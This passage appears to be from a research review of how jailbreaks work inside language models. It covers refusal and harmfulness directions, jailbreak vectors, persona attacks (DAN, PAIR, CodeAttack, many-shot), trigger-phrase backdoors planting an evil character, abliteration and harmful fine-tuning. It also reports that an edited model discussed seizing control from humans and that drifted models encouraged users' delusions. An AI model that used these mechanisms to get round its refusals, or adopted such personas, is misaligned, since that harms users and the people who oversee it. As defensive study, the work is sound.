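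They explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few active at a time. Some features were active in refusals of every category, and others only in particular categories or styles. A direction computed from any one category mixes the shared features with those specific to that category, which would explain why all 11 directions can switch refusal on even though they point different ways.

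Other researchers have searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that cones with several dimensions govern refusal. A cone is a set of directions that includes every positively weighted mixture of them, so it contains infinitely many directions, each able to control refusal. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that a direction computed in one safety-aligned language works in the others, which is evidence of a common mechanism.

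These results are compatible if many refusal directions overlap with a common core. They narrow the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis, because a model edited to remove safety refusals may still say it has no body or ask for missing details. These habits belong to the assistant character, so their survival would be evidence against a return to base-model behavior. But base models also claim to be unable to help, so a test would have to examine the wording of refusals as well as their rate.

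### Recognizing harm without refusing

A jailbroken assistant might comply because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because that representation no longer leads to a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases. They had noticed that removing the template tokens after the user's instruction made chat models refuse much less. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

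Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's activations at the end of the instruction and at the end of the template, separately for harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared these averages with activations for requests that the model had handled wrongly without any jailbreak. Harmful requests that the model had accepted still resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled accepted requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model had refused resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and refused requests at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

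Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

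The first half of this result is strong evidence because the harmfulness direction produced an agreeable word where it would normally produce a refusal. The second half is weaker because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless instruction and a word that can begin a refusal. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the refusal direction also produced "No" for a plainly harmful instruction, so it may make that word more likely whether or not the model judges the instruction harmful. In an exchange about their summary of the work, they agreed that the direction may elicit words of refusal more directly than a decision not to answer.

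On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. One detector classifies a prompt by whether its activations resemble those of harmful or harmless requests. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. So in about three quarters of these cases, the jailbroken assistant still represented the request as harmful while complying with it. The harmfulness signal also largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

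A surviving harmfulness signal is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks always keep the model from detecting harm. It does not show whether the model that answers resembles the assistant or its base. An assistant that had lost only its refusals would be expected to keep the signal, but a base model is trained on a great deal of text about crime and weapons and may well separate harmful requests from harmless ones too.

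### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

In an early attempt to connect the refusal direction to prompt-level jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues studied one near-nonsense string that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat when appended to a request. The string reduced activations along the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had no such effect. It also shifted attention in the parts of the model that contribute most to the direction, from the harmful instruction to the string itself. This plausibly explains how a prompt can suppress refusal without changing the weights, though the evidence covers a single string in a small model.

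Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many more techniques, collecting 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They tested seven chat models, four of them fairly easy to jailbreak. For each effective type, they measured how adding the jailbreak changed the activations at the end of a request, then averaged the change over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector". These vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easier to jailbreak. Translating requests into Italian did not jailbreak the models, and the vector for it was much less similar to the others.

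If the similarity matters, subtracting one jailbreak's vector should also stop other jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues tested this on prompts that had previously succeeded every time. They repeated the test after removing each vector's component along a harmfulness direction. The table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks that still worked in five of the models.

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness part |
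|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

Jailbreaks as different as role-play and strings of nonsense therefore have a common effect on activations, and in most of these models much of that effect is a weaker harmfulness signal. MPT 7B is an exception, since its vectors worked almost as well without the harmfulness part. The jailbreaks that weakened the signal most also did not have the highest success rates. For example, a role-play prompt that succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen weakened it less than many others did. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one.

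This conclusion is open to some doubt because of how Ball and colleagues validated the harmfulness direction. They showed that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would do the same, so some of what they call lost harmfulness could be lost refusal. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' question about harm with the jailbreak vectors would show whether a vector changes the model's judgment of a request or only its readiness to refuse.

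Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) present the opposite case in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five instruction-tuned models. They then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations at the last token of the prompt) to predict whether each attempt would succeed. The probes were more than 80% accurate on the two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

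The probes were less accurate when Kirch and colleagues left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and on many methods the probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral, which has had no explicit safety training, with averages of 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

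The probes may also have failed on unfamiliar attack methods because some methods succeeded far more often than others, so a probe could predict success partly by recognizing the method. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all the methods eventually suppressed refusal in the same way. Kirch and colleagues' interventions also suggest that the methods have something in common. They used a probe trained across the attack methods to alter activations while the models answered plain harmful requests. Average compliance rose from 21% to 41% when they pushed activations toward predicted success, and fell to 5% when they pushed the other way. They acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes did not capture.

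The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Ball and colleagues found that one correction to a model's activations reverses many jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues found that the activation patterns that predict a jailbreak's success differ by attack method. Both results would follow if attacks affect the model differently at first but all have to prevent the same refusal process. A correction applied near that process would then work against many attacks, while a probe that had learned the patterns of one attack would not transfer to others.

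### Directions that are already there

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask what makes these attacks possible in an intact assistant. They treat the step from a harmful prompt to its jailbroken version as a continuous path, and look for small changes to the prompt that move the model toward answering while leaving its harmful meaning alone. They call these refusal-escape directions and define them as

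$$R_Y(X)=P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^{\perp}}\big(J(X)^{*}Y\big).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, written as one vector per token, and $Y$ is a direction near the model's output that separates answering from refusing. $J(X)^{*}Y$ is the change to the prompt that would move the model most strongly along $Y$. The projection $P$ removes any part of that change that would affect how the model represents the prompt's harmful meaning. If nothing is left, the model's choice between answering and refusing depends, to a first approximation, only on that meaning, but if something is left, a jailbreak could use it to influence the choice without changing how the model represents that meaning.

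Chen and colleagues tested five aligned models with five attacks, using 100 pairs of refused and jailbroken prompts for each combination. Adding blank token positions to a harmful prompt was enough to expose such a direction. Nearly all of the local movement from refusing to answering along the path to the jailbroken prompt followed this direction. In many cases the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path. They conclude that successful jailbreaks use directions already present at the original prompt and don't create a separate mechanism.

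That conclusion would fit the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis well, but it depends on an assumption. For each pair, Chen and colleagues represented harmful meaning by the single direction in which the original prompt most affected the choice between answering and refusing. They did not measure that meaning independently. The escape direction at the original prompt is therefore zero by definition. When tokens are added, their effects count as preserving the meaning because the chosen direction does not cover them. Removing one direction from a space with thousands of dimensions would also usually leave most of the movement in place. The experiments show that assistants are sensitive to added text, but cannot confirm that a jailbreak preserves the model's recognition of harm.

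Ball and colleagues' results call into question what Chen and colleagues assume on that point. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two by measuring harmfulness and refusal separately for three attacks. The main results below come from a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed similar patterns.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
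|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

DAN matches Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. The other two match Ball and colleagues' account, in which the model represents the request as less harmful. PAIR is hard to explain with any theory based on one refusal direction, because the assistant complied even though that direction was active. PAIR also differs from the persuasion prompts in Zhao and colleagues' tests, most of which left the harmfulness signal in place, so even attacks that reword a request may work in more than one way.

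Chua and colleagues interpret the signals during the answer as the model recognizing harmful content as it writes it, too late to change course. This could explain why Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 assistant sometimes abandoned a harmful answer after 40 tokens. But Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness direction for this stage by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so the signal may partly reflect the subject of the text already written, and a base model given the same answer might show it too.

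### A refusal-suppressed model in conversation with itself

Most of these experiments use single requests, usually harmful ones. An informal experiment in 2026 instead ran long conversations with two versions of Gemma 4 31B, Google's instruction-tuned model and a variant that a third party had edited to suppress refusal. Each version talked to a copy of itself for up to 50 turns, with written-out reasoning switched off. A conversation stopped early if the model produced the same message six times in a row.

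Given a neutral opening and complete freedom, the original and edited models both drifted into similar loops of blissful farewells. The experimenter then trained classifiers to tell which model had produced a conversation, where guessing would be right half the time. Classifiers using message lengths and how often conversations stopped early were 55% accurate, and those using character counts were 64% accurate. Counts of words and word pairs raised accuracy to 80%, about the same as the 81% from a neural text embedding. The word "fascinating" was more typical of the original model, while "silicon" and "unified" were more typical of the edited one.

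The experimenter repeated the test with openings that ranged from harmless to an explicit invitation to scheme, deceive or do harm. The more an opening invited harm, the easier it was to tell the versions apart. With the most explicit opening, the original model soon raised safety concerns, while the edited model discussed how to take control of the world from humans.

Most of this pattern fits the idea that the edited model is the original assistant without refusal. If so, the versions should differ most where the original would object. An edited model that had become a base model would probably not have kept up such similar conversations on the neutral prompt. The 80% accuracy on that prompt needs a further explanation, since nothing in it calls for a refusal. The experimenter suggests that the edit may have changed more than refusal, so the differences in conversation need not come from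 the missing refusals. A tendency to refuse may also affect how an assistant words its replies when it has nothing to refuse.

A classifier can be highly accurate even when the difference is small. Each message becomes input for the next, so a slight preference for certain words can build up over 50 turns until it is easy to detect. A useful control would be a third version of Gemma with an edit of similar size that leaves refusal intact. If its neutral conversations were just as easy to distinguish from the original's, the side effects of editing would be the more likely cause.

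### The missing pretrained model

The self-chat experiment did not include Gemma's pretrained checkpoint, and the main experiments by Arditi, Joad, Zhao, Ball, Kirch, Chen, Chua and their colleagues also used chat models. Joad and colleagues use "base model" to mean the chat model before steering, and Chua and colleagues use it to mean the assistant before their own safety training. Zhao and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models because people use them more. These studies can show that a jailbreak moves an assistant away from refusing, but not whether it moves the assistant toward its pretrained base model.

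Some work on activations does include pretrained models. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* follows harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints covering the whole training of Olmo 3 7B. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* computes a direction that separates refusal from compliance in nine models, some pretrained and some instruction-tuned. Both papers map directions rather than compare a jailbroken assistant with its base model.

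The comparison itself would be simple. Researchers could run the base model, the assistant and the jailbroken assistant on the same text and record their activations, $a_B$, $a_A$ and $a_J$, at the same layer and token. They would then measure how closely the jailbreak's effect lines up with the difference between assistant and base:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{(a_J-a_A)\cdot(a_B-a_A)}{\lVert a_J-a_A\rVert\,\lVert a_B-a_A\rVert}.$$

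The refusal directions would first have to be removed from both differences. Base models usually refuse less than assistants, so any successful jailbreak would otherwise appear to move toward the base. After that, if a jailbreak fully returns the model to its base, the cosine should be near 1 and the two differences should be about the same length. If it only removes the assistant's refusal, little of its effect should remain, and what remains should have no particular tendency to point toward the base. Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors would be a convenient place to start, since the pretrained versions of Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B are available.

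## Jailbreaks that give the model another persona

Many well-known jailbreaks tell the assistant to be someone else, such as a criminal expert or an AI without rules. If any jailbreak moves a model to another persona, these should. Some research on them also looks for the same characters inside a base model, which partly provides the missing comparison with pretrained models.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

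In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped the characters that the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role they used five system prompts telling the model to play it, and they asked the same 240 questions under every prompt. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each of a role's 1,200 answers was fully, partly or not at all in character.

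They then averaged the model's middle-layer activations over the tokens of the in-character answers to get a vector for each role, with separate vectors for fully and partly in-character answers. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation.

The leading component was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. The researchers also computed a vector for the default assistant from answers to the same questions given without an assigned role. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component and at least 0.27 from either end of the other leading components.

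Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activation and the average of the $n$ vectors $r_i$ for fully played roles:

$$v=\bar{a}_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

This direction is close to the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Projecting an activation onto it gives a single number for how closely the model resembles its usual assistant persona at that moment.

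That number leaves out much of the variation in the model's activations. In ordinary chats, all the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of it, and the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single linear direction can capture everything about the assistant.

However, the axis does affect behavior. The researchers tested the models on 50 roles that resemble the assistant, which the models usually play while still saying that they are AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

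### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues studied jailbreaks using a 2023 collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. They sampled 1,100 combinations of persona and question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone.

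Pushing activations toward the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced harmful answers, but it increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered but changed what it recommended. In one example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, was asked for ways to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It normally proposed vandalism and cyberattacks, but after the push it proposed boycotts and reports to regulators.

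Moving the model back toward the assistant changed the advice it gave, which suggests that these jailbreaks had altered the character giving the advice. If they had only switched off refusal, the move would probably have mainly restored refusals. The evidence is indirect, because pushing the model along one direction does not exactly undo the effect of a prompt.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 conversation openings, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the model's first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful question. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, which, when squared, means that distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

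Moving away from the assistant makes harmful answers possible, but whether the model gives them depends partly on the traits of the character it is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

### The same characters in base models

Lu and colleagues next asked whether the axis exists before post-training. They ran the pretrained Gemma 2 27B on the answers its chat version had written and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model.

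The chat model played all the roles in this test, and the base model only processed the resulting text. The match shows that the base model already distinguishes characters in much the same way as the chat model, but it doesn't show that the base model would portray them similarly.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed self-descriptions with openings such as "My job is to". They sampled 400 completions at each steering strength. When steered toward the assistant end, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly or kind.

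Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is built mainly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The characters that replace the assistant during a jailbreak probably come from pretraining too.

A persona jailbreak starts from a model with a strong default character and moves it toward another particular character. This does not make the model a base model, which has no default character to move away from.

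Researchers could test how much a jailbroken assistant still has in common with its base model by giving the base model a story told by the same character and comparing the two models' word probabilities. If the character is simply inherited from the base model, the probabilities for its next words should be largely similar. They should differ wherever the assistant's layout, predictability or other trained habits remain. Lu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

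### How the assistant comes back

One of their case studies follows a persona jailbreak over a whole conversation. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. Qwen's position on the axis moved far from the assistant, and it gave unethical information on request. It moved further away when it had to invent a life story to answer a question about its background, then back toward the assistant when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research.

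After enough ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range. It had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but it then refused the next one, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

The assistant returned without being asked, while the jailbreak was still in the conversation. This suggests that the jailbreak had displaced the assistant and that familiar work brought the assistant back. A base model might also start to sound like a helpful explainer after a run of how-to questions, but there would be less reason to expect it to start refusing. This was a single conversation with one model, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

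A larger set of conversations helps explain the return. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with no jailbreak. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature. In some cases, a model that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions or failed to recognize a suicidal user's distress.

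The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

A persona adopted during a jailbreak may therefore be less stable than assumed in the "another persona" hypothesis. The model resembles a base model in how closely it follows the text, but unlike a base model, it returns to one particular character when given ordinary requests.

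### Keeping the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a defense called activation capping. It leaves an activation $h$ alone unless its position along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$, in which case it raises the position to exactly $\tau$. With $v$ scaled to length one,

$$h'=h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

If the threshold is 10, an activation at 12 stays where it is. For an activation at 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the position to 10.

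The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on other jailbreaks. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen was still willing to play the broker but suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

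Around 40% of the harmful answers remained. Some persona jailbreaks may work without moving the model far from the assistant. Others may change it in ways the axis does not measure, since the axis does not distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona.

### A feature for toxic characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had already found a more specific signal while investigating why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow domain made it behave badly in general. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the GPT-4o base model, then used it to examine the chat versions. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, grew stronger with fine-tuning and had an especially large effect on the bad behavior.

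In web text, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to offensive passages and jailbreaks. To find out which jailbreaks it responds to, Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 real-world jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They used a language model to pick out the jailbreaks that described a rule-breaking persona in detail.

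The feature's peak strength separated these persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93, meaning that a random persona jailbreak would have a higher peak than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The AUROC for separating persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions was 0.96.

The result supports the idea that persona jailbreaks draw on characters from pretraining, because Wang and colleagues built the set of features from the base model. It also fits the evidence that jailbreak families affect a model in different ways. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the chat model answered like a comically evil character. For example, when offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

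However, the AUROC describes how the model processes the prompt, and a model can represent a villain described in a text without taking on the role. Wang and colleagues did not compare successful prompts with failed ones. Their steering experiment shows that the feature can produce a toxic character, but not that persona jailbreaks depend on it. Suppressing the feature while a model answers these prompts would test this more directly.

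### Character as a latent variable

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (early 2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues examine what happens when a prompt matches a character that a model has already learned. They distinguish character, a lasting disposition inside the model, from persona, the behavior that appears when something activates that disposition. A model could have a malicious character and still behave well until a matching prompt activates it.

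Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on answers that were evil, sycophantic or full of confidently stated fabrications. They then gave the models 100 malicious requests framed to suit the persona. A jailbreak counted as successful only if the answer offered something usable. The table shows the success rates.

| Character | Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | Llama, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 14B, unmodified | Qwen, fine-tuned |
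|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The unmodified models in Su and colleagues' study almost never complied, while those in Lu and colleagues' study usually did. These results don't conflict, because the studies used different prompts and Su and colleagues defined success more strictly. The prompts in Lu and colleagues' study openly assign a persona chosen because it is likely to comply, whereas Su and colleagues avoided role-play keywords. A subtle cue may be enough to bring out a persona only when the model already adopts that persona easily.

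Su and colleagues also trained models to show the evil character when a trigger phrase appeared and to answer normally otherwise. With the trigger, prompts suited to that character succeeded 89% of the time in Llama and 95% in Qwen. Without it, the models still refused 95% and 97% of malicious requests. The same weights can therefore produce either an assistant that refuses or a character that complies, depending on a few words in the prompt.

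In the fine-tuned Qwen model, successful jailbreaks shifted activations toward an "evil" direction, while direct requests that failed did not. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They averaged activations over the answers, so they compared harmful text with refusals, and the harmful content alone might explain part of the difference. Their "aligned base models" are chat models, so the experiments do not show how a model that has only been pretrained would respond.

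### Simulators and the Waluigi effect

The idea that the assistant is one of many characters a language model can play predates these measurements. Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers with it, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022. In these simulator accounts, a persona jailbreak supplies a context in which a different character is speaking, and it doesn't require a fault in the model.

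The Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game hero Luigi, is a more pessimistic prediction that spread online in 2023. The idea is that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because a description of the first already contains most of what defines the second.

One forum commenter applied this idea to jailbreaks and described the assistant persona as "more reversed than erased". The commenter noticed that jailbroken chat models do not produce random web text as base models do, and that they keep odd habits, which the commenter attributed to post-training. For example, GPT-4 at the time had trouble writing a poem without rhymes. Under a popular jailbreak it still rhymed, acknowledged the mistake when the commenter pointed it out, and then rhymed again.

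This informal test used models that are now old, but like a test of variety, it checks something other than refusal. If the commenter is right about where the rhyming came from, the jailbreak changed the assistant's attitude to harm but left at least one of its habits in place.

Lu and colleagues' results support "not erased" better than "reversed". Bards, hermits and ghosts are at the far end of their axis, and a model pushed there tends to become mystical rather than malicious. The toxic persona feature is closer to an inverted assistant, but in web text it activates on unpleasant characters in general.

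Some versions of the Waluigi effect also predict that the change is hard to undo. On this view, a villain has reasons to pretend to be good but a good character has little reason to act like a villain, so a character that behaves badly must be a villain, even if it later behaves well. Qwen's gradual return to the assistant persona in the insider-trading conversation is a counterexample.

### The persona selection model

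The persona selection model turns the simulator idea into a claim about evidence. As Marks and colleagues state it, pretraining gives the model many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, including rude and manipulative versions. Each training example raises the weight of the versions that would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. What remains after post-training is still a spread of possibilities, and the conversation itself can shift it further. Bayes' rule is one way to write this:

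$$P(c\mid x)\propto P(x\mid c)\,P(c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible version of the Assistant, $P(c)$ is its weight after post-training, and $x$ is the conversation so far.

Marks and colleagues use this account to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples act as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the odds against a fully compliant Assistant start at 10,000 to 1, and each example is ten times as likely if the Assistant is fully compliant as if it is not. If the examples are independent evidence, four of them make the odds even, and six make them 100 to 1 in favor.

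In this account, a many-shot jailbreak changes how the model represents the Assistant rather than introducing a new character. The revised Assistant might differ from the usual one only in complying with harmful requests, in which case "another persona" and "assistant minus refusal" describe the same thing. The two hypotheses differ only if other traits change too, for instance if the model becomes ruder or less honest when it answers harmless questions.

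Marks and colleagues accept that models sometimes stop playing any character. If a user asks an assistant to repeat one word many times, the output can eventually break down into text resembling pretraining data. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 received only a placeholder, the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and continued as if it were in the middle of a Python program that sends requests to an AI model. Both happened inside the chat format, but they look much more like a return to the base model than a persona jailbreak does, because no character is answering the user.

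The assistant's preferences can also show up when the model is not writing as the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result. In one example, the model continued with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

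Marks and colleagues suggest that traits of the Assistant may leak into everything the model writes. If they do, a villain played by a jailbroken assistant may differ from the same villain played by its base model. Matching tone would not be enough to show that the two models were behaving alike.

### Who chooses the character?

The persona selection model leaves open whether the characters account for everything an assistant does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the language model is like a neutral operating system that runs the characters, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", an alien agent that only pretends to be the Assistant and could stop pretending. The router view falls between these and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which character to play.

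These views imply different things about a persona jailbreak. If the model is an operating system, the new character is all there is to understand. If it has a router, the jailbreak has affected which character the router selects, and the router may later switch back. If it is a shoggoth, the same hidden agent is behind both characters. Outside a chat, chat models usually write ordinary text like a base model's, with no sign of goals of their own, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong shoggoth views. They think the evidence as a whole does not settle the matter.

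One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that their theory could have explained most of its evidence even if the results had come out the other way. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and the theory's explanation is that malicious people write such code. If the model had stayed benign, the commenter argued, the explanation could have been that most insecure code comes from well-meaning but unskilled programmers. A co-author replied that the training examples looked too flagrant for that, and cited models that began answering as if it were the 19th century after learning to use outdated bird names. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

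The objection also applies to jailbreaks, because the theory can accommodate both kinds. It explains many-shot jailbreaks as a change in the model's picture of the Assistant, and near-nonsense strings as causing errors in how the model plays the Assistant. The theory would be easier to test if it also predicted side effects. It should predict that a persona jailbreak changes the model's answers to harmless questions in ways that suit the character, and that a nonsense string does not.

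Another commenter doubted that the distinction between the model and the Assistant would survive much more reinforcement learning, which makes a model less like a text predictor. Marks and colleagues also expect that a very large increase in post-training could weaken their account, although they had not found it a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. The Assistant Axis results do not settle this, because Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models, and the only model they tested that was trained to reason at length was Qwen, with its reasoning mode switched off. Models with much heavier reinforcement learning may be harder to move out of the assistant persona, or may have a default character that looks less like anyone in the pretraining data.

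## Jailbreaks by retraining, and how the resulting models differ

A persona prompt does not change an assistant's weights, so the assistant can return to its usual behavior later in the same conversation. Retraining the model or editing its weights changes it in every conversation, even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Researchers can therefore test such a model on mathematics, honesty or self-description without a jailbreak prompt.

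### Three routes to the same harmfulness

Kabir and Tiganj jailbroke two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each by abliteration and by two kinds of training. In harmful supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that comply with harmful requests. In harmful reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a second model rewards those that comply.

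All three routes produced models that scored about 4.6 to 5 on a five-point harmfulness scale. The original Qwen assistant scored 1.04 on one set of requests and 1.60 on the other.

The paper's first version, *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, and its revision, *Behind Harmful Compliance*, differ considerably in some of their figures. The table gives the first version's scores on tests of grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), following precise instructions (IFEval), avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and avoiding social stereotypes (BBQ).

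| Test | Model | Original assistant | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen | 71.3 | 9.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 84.6 | 0.7 | 81.5 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | Qwen | 68.9 | 24.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| IFEval | Llama | 60.3 | 23.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 62.9 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 55.0 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 50.8 |
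| BBQ | Qwen | 77.2 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| BBQ | Llama | 64.1 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 62.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage. Reinforcement learning and abliteration changed Qwen little on these tests, much as the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis predicts, though abliteration also lowered its accuracy at recognizing toxic statements from 83.4 to 68.4. The hypothesis fits Llama less well, because reinforcement learning removed more than its refusals. Llama's performance in mathematics barely dropped, but it lost 10 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on BBQ.

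In the revised version, the Qwen assistant scores 83.8 on GSM8K before retraining, 74.6 after supervised fine-tuning, and 83.7 after reinforcement learning. The routes rank in the same order as in the first version, but supervised fine-tuning now lowers the score by 9 points instead of 62. The near-total collapse in the first version was probably a result of how that particular training went, not something harmful fine-tuning always causes. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge in the revision that they did not repeat the training with different random seeds or match the training settings between routes.

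### Recognizing harm after retraining

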